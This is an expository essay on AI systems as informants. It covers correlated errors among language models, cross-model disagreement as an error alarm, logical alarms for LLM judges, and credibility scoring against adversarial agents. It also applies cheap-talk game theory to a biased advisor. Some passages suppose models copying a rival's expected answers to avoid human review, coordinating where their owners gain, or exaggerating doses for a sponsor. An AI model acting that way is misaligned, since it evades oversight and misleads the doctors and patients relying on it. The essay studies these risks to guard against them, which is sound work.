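Two accurate models will often agree because both are right, so researchers look at how often they agree when both are wrong. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used two public collections of answers to multiple-choice questions, one from HuggingFace with 349 models and 12,032 questions, and one from Stanford's Helm project with 71 models and 14,042 questions. For every pair of models, Kim and colleagues took the questions that both got wrong and counted how often they chose the same wrong answer.

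When two models on Helm both missed a question, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the wrong answers. On HuggingFace the average was 42%, compared with 12.7% for random picking. One Helm pair, made up of a Google model and a model from the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer on more than 99.8% of the questions both missed. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two.

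A shared developer explained only a little of this agreement. It raised agreement on wrong answers by 2.2 percentage points on Helm and 6.6 on HuggingFace, where a shared base architecture added another 7.6. Accuracy mattered more on Helm, where two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on their mistakes about 13.5 points more often than two average models. On HuggingFace, the difference was about 5 points.

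Models can easily agree on wrong answers more often than random picking would predict, because some wrong answers are tempting to anyone. Errors in the answer key could also inflate the figures, since good models would agree on the true answer and the scoring would count this as a shared mistake. The measure is useless on questions with only two options, where any two wrong answers must match. The doctor needs to know how often two systems are wrong about the same patients.

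Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use a measure that takes this into account. They calculate how often two models would choose the same option, and compare it with how often two independent models of the same accuracy would do so:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A κ of 0 means that the models agree no more than independent ones would, and 1 means that they always agree. Two independent models that are each right on 90% of two-option questions would agree on 82% of them (81% both right, 1% both wrong). If two models with the same accuracy agree on 91%, their κ is 0.5. The full version, called CAPA, uses the probability a model gives to each option instead of just its top choice.

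Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with models from other developers in the same band. On two benchmarks of difficult questions, similarity between models rose strongly with accuracy. Question difficulty explained little of this trend. A company building one of its models from another cannot explain it either, because the study compared only models from different developers.

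Shared mistakes also affect models that check other models. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key for the rest, it overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked their mistakes as correct when it had made the same ones. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge free-text answers and found that, at equal accuracy, the judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them. A doctor who asks Cedar to check Alder's answer should therefore expect Cedar to miss some of the mistakes it would have made itself.

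### Three forecasters that count as 1.2

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) measured this redundancy in forecasts by three models from different companies, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each model gave a probability of "yes" for each of 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose outcomes were already known. The error was this probability minus the outcome, counting "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0. The errors of any two models had a correlation of 0.74 to 0.82, with a mean of 0.77 across the pairs. Leaving out 154 questions whose outcomes the models might have seen in training barely changed the mean.

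A standard formula turns this correlation into an effective number of informants. If *n* forecasters have equally variable errors and every pair has correlation *r*, the variance of their average error is (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n* times the variance for a single forecaster. The variance for *m* independent forecasters would be 1/*m* times that of one, so the group is equivalent to

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

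independent forecasters. For three models with *r* = 0.77, this is 3/2.54, or about 1.2. Adding more models with the same correlation could never take the number above 1/0.77, or 1.3. Spiro cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, at which three people would count as between 1.9 and 2.5.

A high correlation of this kind can arise even if the models share no biases. The same outcome enters every model's error, so events that nobody could have foreseen push all the errors in the same direction. Two forecasters who independently picked random probabilities around 50%, with a standard deviation of 0.2, would have an error correlation of about 0.86 on questions where "yes" and "no" were equally common. The human figures come from other research, so they may not be directly comparable. Better evidence of a shared bias is that all three models overestimated the chance of "yes",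 by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which averaging their forecasts would not remove.

Averaging several models' forecasts can still help when their effective number is only 1.2. The Brier score is the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, so lower is better. The best of the three models scored 0.161, and Spiro's figures imply that a plain average of all three forecasts would have scored about 0.150. The Metaculus community's combined forecast scored 0.084, so adding the other two models would have closed only a small part of the gap between the best model and the community.

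### A vote of fifteen models

More recent models show the same problem in law. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 305 four-option multiple-choice questions without internet access. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The majority answer was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%.

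Following the majority of the fifteen models would have helped a lawyer who didn't know which one to trust. The average model scored about 75%, the vote scored almost ten points higher, and only four models beat it. Manrique and colleagues conclude that majority voting does not help, which is true for someone who already knew which model was best. Weighting the models by their past accuracy might have improved on the vote, which counted the weakest model, at 57.7%, as much as the strongest.

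Even so, the vote was far less accurate than a vote among independent models could have been. With fifteen independent voters averaging 75% accuracy, the majority would be correct about 98% of the time.

Manrique and colleagues also point out that at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, and infer that the models collectively knew the answers. That figure is weak evidence of knowledge. If fifteen people guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right 98.7% of the time.

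Some of the shared failures came from flaws in the questions. Two of the hardest questions were about an official resolution that the models had not been given. Another included "thirty percent (10%)" among its options, and only one of fifteen models gave the answer marked correct in the key. Errors like this in a question can make good models look as if they share a misconception.

### Making informants less alike

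Wright (2024), in *The Value of Independence between Experts*, distinguishes experts who make up their own minds from experts who bring different skills and knowledge. Ten identical experts who each decide alone are like one expert checking the same evidence ten times. Keeping AI systems from seeing one another's answers prevents copying, but it doesn't change what they learned in common.

Wright also warns against treating dependence as harmful in itself. The philosopher Finnur Dellsén offered a proof that agreement is more reliable among experts who decide more independently. Experts who influence one another agree more often, and Wright objects that Dellsén assumes all of this extra agreement is on false claims. If it were all on true claims, the result would be reversed.

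When the three systems in the example sometimes shared a draw, unanimous correct answers rose from 51% to 68% of cases, but unanimous mistakes rose from 0.8% to 12.3%, so agreement became weaker evidence. Discussion can instead make agreement stronger evidence. One of Wright's imagined experts shows a colleague how facts the colleague already knew rule out an alternative. Both then accept the right answer, which neither could have reached alone.

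Using models from different developers is the easiest precaution, but the evidence on whether it works is discouraging. Spiro's three models came from three companies, and the rising similarity that Goel and colleagues found was between models from different developers. Kim and colleagues' regressions suggest that avoiding a shared developer helps by only a few points. Manrique and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.5 agreed more closely with Gemini 3.1 Pro than with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is also from Anthropic. But that comparison includes correct answers, so two strong models would look similar even if their mistakes were unrelated.

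Using a model with a different architecture might help more. A different architecture was associated with noticeably less overlap on HuggingFace, but a preliminary analysis by Goel and colleagues suggests that even Mamba, a design unlike that of most language models, may not be different enough. Choosing less accurate models would reduce the overlap but lead to more mistakes.

Using models trained on different data would address a more likely cause of the correlation. Spiro lists overlapping training data, similar training on human feedback and similar architectures as possible explanations for the correlated forecasts, but did not test them separately. None of these four studies used a panel of models trained on deliberately different data, so they cannot show how much more independent such models would be.

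Goel and colleagues have indirect evidence that differences between models are useful. They trained stronger models on the answers of weaker ones, using 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks. The stronger model improved more when the two had initially made different mistakes. The correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85, but shrank to −0.35 once they allowed for the gap in accuracy between the models. They caution that showing cause and effect would require a way to make models less similar without making them worse.

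Giving informants different evidence may be more practical than finding different models. In Goldman's terms, experts who rely on separate experiments reach their beliefs by separate routes. The doctor could have one system work only from randomised trials and another only from the records of patients who took the drugs. The two systems might still misread their sources in the same way, but a flaw in one trial would no longer mislead both. For the Colombian questions that depended on a missing document, supplying the document would have helped more than adding a sixteenth model.

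A human colleague may also offer an independent opinion, but the colleague may have consulted the same chatbot, and models may have learned human mistakes in training. Spiro compared average errors across five subject areas and found that, before ChatGPT appeared, human forecasters and models had similar patterns of error (a correlation of 0.87). Five areas are too few to be conclusive, and the similarity disappeared on later questions.

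A hospital could also measure the overlap instead of assuming that its systems are independent. Suppose it has 1,000 past cases in which the better drug is now known, and A was better in 500 of them. If all three systems recommended A in 342 of the cases where A was better and in 62 of those where B was better, their agreement on A has a likelihood ratio of 342/62, or about 5.5, whatever caused their shared mistakes. Like any track record, this ratio may not hold for other questions, and it would be badly wrong if the systems coordinated only where their owners had something to gain.

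## What disagreement between models reveals

If one of the two drugs is better for the patient, and Alder recommends A while Birch recommends B, then one of the systems is wrong, and the doctor needs no medical knowledge to see that. If they agree, the doctor can't tell from this whether both are right or both are wrong. Disagreement can therefore serve as an alarm, and its usefulness depends on how many errors it catches and how often it gives false alarms.

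### Measuring a split

Till, Smeaton and colleagues (2025), in *Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations*, set out a simple procedure. They put one question to several models separately, and several times to each, since a model's answer can change from one attempt to the next. They then group the answers that mean the same thing. With multiple-choice questions this only requires comparing the chosen options, but with free text another model may have to judge whether two answers are equivalent. The largest group supplies the final answer, and a quantity called entropy measures how divided the answers were:

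H = −Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ

Here *p*ᵢ is the share of the answers that fall in group *i*. Suppose the doctor asks Alder, Birch and Cedar four times each. If all twelve answers recommend A, H is 0. It is 0.56 if nine recommend A and three recommend B, and 0.69 if they split evenly. The doctor could follow the majority when H is low, and otherwise hold off or investigate. The cutoff should depend on how much harm a wrong prescription would do compared with the burden of investigating.

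A nine-to-three split can arise in different ways. Every system may be unsure, with each recommending A three times and B once. Or Alder and Birch may have recommended A every time, while Cedar recommended B three times out of four. Asking Alder repeatedly would reveal the doubt in the first case, but not Cedar's dissent in the second.

*Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues, 2026) separates the two by measuring how much a model's answers differ from other models' answers, then subtracting how much its own answers differ from one another. At the rates above, an answer from Alder differs from another system's answer 37.5% of the time in both cases. If every system is unsure, two answers from Alder also differ 37.5% of the time, so the result is zero. If only Cedar dissents, Alder's answers never differ from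 one another, so the full 37.5% remains, and only comparison with another model could reveal it.

### Counting errors without an answer key

Disagreement over many questions also limits how accurate the models can be. Suppose Alder and Birch answer 100 yes-or-no questions each and differ on 30. Exactly one of them was wrong on each of those 30, so they made at least 30 errors in their 200 answers, and their average accuracy is at most 85%. It could be much lower, since both may have been wrong on any of the 70 questions where they agreed.

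Adding a third system does not show which one is wrong. Suppose Alder and Birch differ on only 4 yes-or-no questions, and each of them differs from Cedar on 30. Cedar must then disagree with both of them on 28 questions. On each of these, either Cedar is wrong or both of the others are, and the counts are consistent with either explanation.

*No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) uses this kind of reasoning to build alarms for models that grade other models' work. The user sets a minimum accuracy, and a program checks every possible make-up of the missing answer key. If no answer key would let all the graders meet the minimum, at least one of them must fall below it.

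The paper's example uses 25 pairs of chatbot answers. GPT-4 and a panel of people each decided whether the first answer was better, the second was better, or the two were tied. One grader's totals were 5, 10 and 10, in that order, and the other's were 4, 18 and 3. Suppose we require both graders to correctly identify more than 70% of the cases of each kind. The grader who declared only 3 ties could meet this requirement only if there were at most 4 real ties. By the same reasoning, the smaller totals of 4 and 10 for the other two verdicts mean that the first answer was better in at most 5 pairs and the second in at most 14. These limits add up to only 23 of the 25 pairs, so at least one grader missed the 70% requirement.

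A companion paper, *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (2025), reports that the alarm would sound for any minimum accuracy above 46%. That threshold appears to be too low. If the first answer was better in 6 pairs and the second in 15, with 4 ties, both graders could have correctly identified at least two-thirds of the cases of each kind and still disagreed on the pairs they did. The alarm should therefore sound only for a minimum above about 67%.

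Comparing only the models' totals can miss a disagreement. Over 20 questions, two graders might each declare 10 wins for the first answer and 10 ties, but never give the same verdict on the same question. Because their totals are identical, comparing totals would reveal nothing wrong. Comparing the verdicts question by question shows at least 20 errors, one for each question, so the graders cannot both be right more than half the time. Corrada-Emmanuel therefore adds constraints in layers, first from each model's totals and then from the counts for every pair of models. An earlier paper, *A logical alarm for misaligned binary classifiers* (2024), describes the same layers for yes-or-no questions and continues them to larger groups of models.

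These alarms have no false positives as long as every question has a right answer. Corrada-Emmanuel compares them to smoke alarms because they can show that a grader is faulty but not which one.

Estimating the models' accuracy requires stronger assumptions. *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data* (2014) covers what we can learn if the models err independently. Suppose two models have the same accuracy *p*, err independently, and differ on 30% of yes-or-no questions. Then 2*p*(1 − *p*) = 0.3, so each model is about 82% accurate, provided both do better than guessing. If the models tend to make the same mistakes, this estimate is too high.

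### A second model or more samples from the first

Asking one model the same question repeatedly is simpler than consulting several models, and it can reveal when the model is guessing, because guesses tend to vary. But it doesn't catch a wrong answer that the model gives every time. Xue, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Verify when Uncertain*, found that methods based on repeated sampling were already close to the best that such samples allow, and that adding a second model raised this limit.

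*Zero-knowledge LLM hallucination detection and mitigation through fine-grained cross-model consistency* (Goel, Schwartz and Qi, 2025) tested both approaches on 847 responses in which people had marked the factual errors. Its tool, FINCH-ZK, has several models answer reworded versions of the question. A judge model then compares each sentence of the original response with these answers, and the tool flags the response if the answers contradict any sentence strongly enough. The table compares FINCH-ZK with SelfCheckGPT, which samples a single model, and with a version of FINCH-ZK that took all its samples from Claude 4 Sonnet. The false alarm rates follow from the published recall and balanced accuracy.

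| Method | Wrong responses flagged | Correct responses flagged |
|---|---|---|
| SelfCheckGPT, one model | 53.5% | 9.5% |
| FINCH-ZK, one model | 51.8% | 7.6% |
| FINCH-ZK, several models | 53.2% | 5.2% |

Using several models reduced false alarms but caught hardly any more errors. Every method missed almost half of the wrong responses.

In other tests, a second model also separated right answers from wrong ones better than repeated sampling from the first model. These tests report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher alarm score than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) compared one answer from a second model with ten samples from the first. The second model did better on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam (0.756 against 0.611), and on GSM8K,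 a set of school mathematics problems (0.898 against 0.728). Repeated sampling did slightly better on trivia questions without a supporting passage (0.804 against 0.789).

The second model in this comparison was always more accurate than the first by at least five percentage points, so part of the advantage may come from asking a better model. Gorbett and Jana also tried a signal that needs less computation, based on how low a probability the second model assigns to the first one's answer. On MMLU, this signal worked about as well whether the two models were close in accuracy or far apart. On trivia with a supporting passage, a much stronger second model helped. For one pair of nearly equal models, the signal scored 0.42, worse than chance, while the first model's own uncertainty scored 0.847.

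Researchers disagree about when to query a second model. Xue and colleagues save money by querying it only when repeated sampling from the first gives an unclear result. Hamidieh and colleagues found that this approach skips the cases where a second model is most useful, because disagreement between models separated right from wrong answers best when the first model's answers hardly varied. They compared two samples from each of five small models with ten samples from one, and the mixed samples gave a higher average AUROC on all ten tasks. With larger models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, adding other models' answers raised the AUROC from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o, but only from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

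Till and colleagues assembled 586 teams of strong models with similar abilities. Given the same total number of samples, 92% of the teams detected errors better than their best member did alone. The average gain was less than 2% over the best member and 5.6% over the median member. The comparison with the median member is more relevant to a doctor who does not know which system is best.

### False alarms and missed errors

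Disagreement can be a false alarm when a question has several good answers. If drugs A and B would work equally well, Alder and Birch can disagree without either being wrong. Hamidieh and colleagues found disagreement least informative for summaries, since two very different summaries can both be accurate. *Cross-model disagreement as a reference-free signal for prioritizing human review*, a study of medical transcription, found that only about 56% of the high-risk words flagged by disagreement were real errors. Such flags can still be useful if checking a word takes a few seconds.

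A single disagreement can also expose an error that every other check has missed. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) describes a project in which AI models translated software. One wrong translation had passed the project's tests, and the researchers found it only because a second model, which they had tried in order to save money, behaved differently on that code.

Looking for disagreement between models misses the errors they share, and the number of these varies widely between tasks. In *A comparative benchmark of DeepSeek-R1 on the USMLE*, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o1 pro agreed on 257 of 321 medical exam questions and were right on 244 of these, so they shared only 13 errors. Disagreement revealed less when models marked students' short answers. *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring* (2026) reports 89 cases in which all three models made the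 same error. Each model made between 154 and 169 errors, so looking for disagreement would have missed more than half of any one model's errors.

*Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested a rule that a clinic might use to sort patients' messages by urgency. Two models label each message, and the clinic accepts the label if they agree and has a person decide if they do not. Depending on the pair, the models disagreed on 32% to 43% of the 300 messages, and the labels they agreed on were right only 54% to 60% of the time. Agreement that a patient could manage at home was fairly reliable, but agreement that a clinician should see the patient within a day or two was right only about a quarter of the time. The models were small, and researchers rather than clinicians settled the correct labels, so some apparent errors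 may be matters of judgement. Even so, the clinic would need a separate rule for each label.

### Weighting informants by their past contributions

In all of these tests, the models were making honest mistakes. If some informants are trying to mislead, a majority vote may favour their answers, so the principal might instead give more weight to informants whose past answers have helped.

Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025), in *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*, built a system that does this. Each agent starts with the same credibility score, for example 0.5. The agents answer a question, usually after exchanging messages, and the system combines their answers, giving more weight to those with higher scores. An outside judge model then rates the combined answer from −1 to 1 and estimates how much each agent contributed to it. The system updates each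 score:

new score = old score × (1 + *η* × contribution × rating)

The learning rate, *η*, sets how quickly scores change. Suppose *η* is 0.5, two agents each have a score of 0.5, and the combined answer is completely wrong, with a rating of −1. The score of the agent that contributed 0.6 to the answer drops to 0.35, while the score of the one that contributed 0.1 drops to 0.475. Agents that repeatedly steer the group towards wrong answers therefore lose influence.

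In the main experiments, three of the five agents had instructions to introduce subtle errors. A coordinator that saw credibility scores was more accurate than one that did not for nearly every combination of model and task. With Llama 3.2 on GSM8K, the scores raised accuracy by 20 points to 43%. On mathematics and statistics questions from MMLU, accuracy stayed near 31% whether one or four of the five agents were adversaries, while simpler ways of combining answers never exceeded 24%. These questions have four options, so guessing would score 25%, and the system did only about 6 points better than that.

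A plain majority vote beat credibility scoring on GSM8K, even when most of the agents were adversaries. Some adversaries had switched to the correct answer during discussion. Ebrahimi and colleagues suggest that these adversaries either were hiding their role or had been persuaded by the honest agents.

The scores can overcome a dishonest majority only because the judge adds information from outside the group. Scores that rewarded agreement with the majority would strengthen the adversaries. The judge in these experiments, GPT-4o mini, was stronger than the agents. Replacing it with Llama 3.2 reduced the best GSM8K result by 54%. Ebrahimi and colleagues acknowledge that if a better judge is available, it may make more sense to give it the question directly.

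A hospital could score the models by patients' outcomes, which would be slower but would not depend on another model. But Alder could still earn its score on questions that do not affect its sponsor.

### Tracing a disagreement to something checkable

The doctor can also try to settle the disagreement. Suppose Alder forecasts that a patient on drug A will have healthy kidneys in five years, and Birch forecasts kidney failure. They agree about the kidneys' condition today, so their forecasts must diverge at some point during the five years. The doctor asks both systems for a forecast at 30 months. If the forecasts differ, the doctor asks about 15 months next, and if they match, about 45 months. Each round halves the interval, so six rounds are enough to narrow 60 months to one.

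The doctor might find that the forecasts start to differ in the fourth month, when Birch expects a blood test to show damage and Alder does not. The doctor can then test the forecasts at four months instead of waiting five years, and records of patients who have already taken the drug for that long may provide the answer immediately. If the forecasts differ, then agree, then differ again, this search might miss the earliest difference, so the doctor should also ask directly about the first few months.

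Forecasts are usually probabilities, so a single case tells us little about which forecast is better. Suppose Alder puts the chance of damage by the fourth month at 10%, and Birch puts it at 20%. One patient without damage favours Alder's forecast by a ratio of only 0.9/0.8, or about 1.1. If the records cover 100 similar patients and 10 of them had damage, the ratio is about 39 in Alder's favour.

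The main objection is that two systems might agree on everything anyone can check and differ only on the rest. They might make the same forecasts for the next three months but different ones for five years from now. Each might also base its view on patterns in more cases than any person could read, and there may be no shorter argument for it. The doctor would then have no way to choose between them.

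One reply is that a disagreement worth caring about must eventually affect some outcome. Either the systems also disagree about something the doctor can check earlier, or the doctor can wait for the outcome. Most claims can eventually be checked with some effort, and systems that make many of them will build up track records.

This works well for decisions that doctors make often and whose effects show early. It helps much less when the harm is slow or the choice is irreversible, since learning in the fifth year that Birch was right comes too late to help a patient who has already taken drug A. The reply also assumes that the systems give honest forecasts at each step. A biased system could copy its rival's short-term forecasts and leave the doctor nothing to test.

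### When no alarm sounds

Disagreement does not reveal errors that all the models share. *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026) accepts a label when two models agree and bounds the rate of unnoticed errors by multiplying the models' error rates. Two models that are each wrong 10% of the time would then agree on a wrong answer at most 1% of the time. This bound holds only if the models err independently. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) adds to the evidence that they do not, reporting an average error correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different providers.

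Informants may also learn that disagreement brings scrutiny. Suppose the hospital sends a case to a pharmacist whenever Alder and Birch differ, and otherwise accepts their shared recommendation. If Birch would lose credibility under the pharmacist's review, it does better by giving whatever answer it expects from Alder. It can do this without communicating with Alder, because models' answers are often easy to predict. A provider could cause the same behaviour unintentionally by training its model to avoid triggering reviews. The hospital would see fewer disagreements and might conclude that its systems had improved.

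The hospital can protect itself by also reviewing some cases where the systems agree. *LLM-Assisted Review Prioritization for German Statutory Health Insurance Websites* (2026) uses disagreement between models to build a review queue, but does not treat agreement as grounds for closing a case. Checking every agreed case would defeat the purpose of using disagreement as an alarm, but a random sample may reveal a problem. If 5% of the agreed recommendations are wrong, a random sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. Random selection also reduces the systems' incentive to agree, because they cannot predict which cases the hospital will review. The pharmacist must still be able to recognise a wrong recommendation that both systems support.

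## What one biased informant can credibly say

A doctor with only one AI system cannot compare its reports with another source's. Suppose the doctor has already chosen drug A and asks Alder what dose to give. The maker of drug A earns more from larger doses, so Alder favours a dose slightly higher than is best for the patient. The doctor knows about this bias but cannot check the evidence Alder has read.

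Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much a biased informant can convey. In the simplest version of their model, the state is a number between 0 and 1, and every value is equally likely. The informant sees the state and sends a message to the principal, who sees only the message and chooses an action. The principal wants the action to equal the state, while the informant wants it to equal the state plus *b*. Each party's loss is the square of the distance between the chosen action and the one it wants. The message is *cheap talk*, meaning that it affects these losses only through the principal's action, the principal cannot check it, and it binds nobody. Both parties know the setup, including *b*.

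In the doctor's case, suppose the scale runs from 0 to 100 mg and *b* is 0.08, so Alder always favours a dose 8 mg above the best one.

### Why an exact dose is not credible

Suppose the doctor prescribes whatever dose Alder reports. If the best dose is 40 mg, Alder does best by reporting 48. A doctor who expects this will subtract 8 mg from every report, but Alder can still get 48 mg by reporting 56. The doctor should now subtract 16 mg. However much the doctor subtracts, Alder does best by adding 8 mg more than that.

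Changing the wording does not help. If the doctor could work out the exact dose from Alder's messages, Alder could send the message for 48 mg when the right dose is 40. Wolitzky (2024) proves in *Lecture 4*, part of an MIT course on game theory, that in equilibrium the principal, here the doctor, can take only a limited number of different actions. In this version of the model, those actions must be at least 2*b*, or 16 mg, apart. For any two doses that the doctor prescribes after different messages, there is a state at which Alder is indifferent between them, and the dose it favours there lies halfway between the two. Alder steers the doctor to the lower dose only when the state is at or below that one, so the lower dose cannot exceed that state and must be at least 8 mg below the dose Alder favours there. The higher dose is equally far above the favoured dose, so the two doses are at least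 16 mg apart.

This argument holds only if the scale is continuous. If drug A came only in steps of 25 mg, Alder could credibly report the best step, because overstating it by one step would put the dose 17 mg above the one Alder favours, while reporting it truthfully would put the dose only 8 mg below. Exact reports remain credible as long as the bias is no more than half a step.

### Why a vague report can be credible

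Vague reports work for a similar reason, since they prevent Alder from exaggerating slightly. Suppose Alder can report only which of a few intervals contains the best dose. To push the dose up, it would have to report a higher interval, and that may raise the dose by more than it wants.

The boundaries have to be in the right places. Call them *t*₀ = 0, *t*₁, *t*₂ and so on up to *t*ₙ = 1. When the informant reports the interval from *t*ⱼ₋₁ to *t*ⱼ, the principal's best action is the midpoint, *a*ⱼ. An informant whose state is exactly on a boundary must be indifferent between reporting the interval below and the interval above. If it preferred the upper one, an informant just below the boundary would prefer it too, and would misreport. Indifference means that the action it favours is halfway between the two midpoints:

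*t*ⱼ + *b* = (*a*ⱼ + *a*ⱼ₊₁)/2 = (*t*ⱼ₋₁ + 2*t*ⱼ + *t*ⱼ₊₁)/4

Multiplying by four and rearranging gives

*t*ⱼ₊₁ − *t*ⱼ = (*t*ⱼ − *t*ⱼ₋₁) + 4*b*

Each interval is therefore longer than the one before it by 4*b*. Reports of high states are the vaguest, because those are the states the informant is tempted to claim. If there are *n* intervals and the first has length *ℓ*, their lengths must add up to 1:

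*nℓ* + 2*bn*(*n* − 1) = 1

With *b* = 0.08 and three intervals, 3*ℓ* + 0.96 = 1, so the first interval is about 0.013 long. Four intervals would require 4*ℓ* + 1.92 = 1, which would make *ℓ* negative, so an equilibrium can have at most three.

| Alder's report | Where the best dose lies | What the doctor prescribes |
|---|---|---|
| Very low | 0 to 1.3 mg | 0.7 mg |
| Medium | 1.3 to 34.7 mg | 18.0 mg |
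| High | 34.7 to 100 mg | 67.3 mg |

If the best dose is 30 mg, Alder favours 38 mg. Reporting "medium" leads to a dose of 18 mg, which is 20 mg below what Alder favours, while reporting "high" leads to 67 mg, which is 29 mg above it. Alder has no reason to exaggerate, because "medium" leads to a dose closer to the one it favours.

The squared error in an interval of length *ℓ* averages *ℓ*²/12, and the state falls in that interval with probability *ℓ*. Summing *ℓ*³/12 over the three intervals gives an expected squared error of about 0.026. Without any message, the doctor would prescribe 50 mg and the error would be 1/12, or 0.083. With full revelation, it would be zero. The typical miss, measured by the square root of the expected squared error, is about 16 mg with Alder's reports and 29 mg without them. Nearly all of the improvement comes from the boundary near 35 mg, since an equilibrium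 with two intervals, divided at 34 mg, has an error of 0.027.

The model does not determine which equilibrium the parties will reach. In one, called babbling, Alder's reports carry no information and the doctor ignores them, as described earlier. Crawford and Sobel showed that, before the informant sees the state, both parties expect to do better in equilibria with more intervals. They also showed that the principal learns more from the most informative equilibrium when the parties' preferences are closer.

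Wolitzky describes a later argument for expecting the most informative equilibrium. With only two intervals, a report of "low" would lead to a dose of 17 mg. An informant that saw a best dose of 0 would favour 8 mg, so it would rather convince the doctor of the truth and get 0, which is closer to 8 than 17 is. This admission seems believable from an informant known to favour high doses. With three intervals, the informant no longer wants to make it.

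Alder's bias also hurts Alder. Its expected loss is the doctor's expected squared error plus *b*². This loss is about 0.033 in the best equilibrium, but would be only 0.006 if Alder could credibly reveal the state. Alder would therefore gain by committing to honest reports before seeing the evidence, as a provider might by fixing its model's policy in advance, but cheap talk doesn't allow such commitments. The result also assumes that the doctor cannot consult a second informant.

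### Conditions that make a biased report more informative

An informant that wants drug A prescribed regardless of the evidence can still be credible on some questions. Wolitzky gives an example from Chakraborty and Harbaugh. A seller has two products, and a buyer will take at most one. The seller earns the same from either and wants only to make a sale. It can credibly tell the buyer which product suits them better, and doing so raises the chance of a sale from one half to two thirds. Similarly, if the maker of drug A sold two versions at the same profit, the doctor could believe Alder about which version was better, but not about whether either was better than drug B.

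It also helps if the informant loses something by lying. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik 2008) assumes that this loss grows with the size of the lie. The loss might come from random audits, the work of falsifying data or a dislike of lying. In the equilibria Kartik studies, the informant almost always exaggerates, and the principal expects this and discounts the report. An informant that reported honestly would do worse, because the principal would discount the honest report too. The principal can infer low states exactly from the exaggerated reports, but not the highest ones, because the informant runs out of room to exaggerate at the top of the scale.

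As the penalty for lying rises, the informant exaggerates less and the principal learns more. *Truth and Deception* (2026) also finds that penalizing biased reports lets the informant communicate more than the intervals of cheap talk allow, although a higher penalty leads the informant to pass on more of the noise in imprecise language. A hospital could create such a penalty by auditing the doses Alder reports and charging its maker for those that turn out to be too high.

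### Eight language models in the same game

In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models behave as Crawford and Sobel's theory predicts. They gave each model the state to six decimal places, the value of *b* and both parties' payoffs, and asked for one short message to the receiver. One version of the prompt was neutral, one told the model to maximise its own payoff, and one stressed honesty. They used five values of *b* and the same 200 states each time. With later additions, the study covered eight models and 39,569 calls. Four of the eight (GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi-K3) were reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering.

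The receiver was a program that learned from some of a model's messages how to estimate the state, then did so for the rest. To measure how much information the messages conveyed, Hasani Balyani and colleagues divided the states and the estimates into 20 equal bins and calculated how much knowing the estimate's bin reduced uncertainty about the state's bin. They scaled the result so that 1 means the message always identifies the right bin and 0 means it reveals nothing. A message that revealed only whether the state was above or below one half would score about 0.23.

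| Bias *b* | Most intervals possible in equilibrium | Information in that equilibrium | Information the models conveyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No limit | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

These averages leave out Llama 3.3 70B, which broke the required format in 16.4% of its replies. The other models conveyed less information as their bias grew, as the theory predicts, but still 1.8 to 4.5 times as much as in the most informative equilibrium. They mostly reported the state plus their bias rather than becoming vague. When *b* was 0.01, 99.5% of reports were within 0.002 of that sum.

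The receiving program could undo the exaggeration by subtracting the bias, so the models gained nothing from it. A doctor who knew such an informant's bias *b* could do the same. Even a doctor who took the inflated number at face value would prescribe only 8 mg too much each time. The squared error would be 0.0064, about a quarter of the expected error in the best equilibrium, so this kind of exaggeration would be better for the patient than strategic vagueness.

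### Naming the number of intervals

Hasani Balyani and colleagues then ran a version whose prompt described the equilibrium as a set of intervals and gave the number of intervals but not their boundaries. Gemini 3.5 Flash stated a correct equilibrium interval in 84% to 99% of its messages, depending on the bias, and GPT-5.5 in 65% to 80%. Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi-K3 did so less often, and the four non-reasoning models essentially never did.

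This might mean the reasoning models worked out the boundaries, or that they remembered a textbook formula. To check, the researchers gave the models a number that was too high by two, for which no equilibrium exists. Only Gemini 3.5 Flash showed signs of checking the instruction against the game. It ignored the instruction and stated an interval from the true equilibrium in 9% to 35% of its messages, while no other model did so more than 2% of the time. GPT-5.5 mostly sent labels such as "Interval 9", which matched the impossible number it had received.

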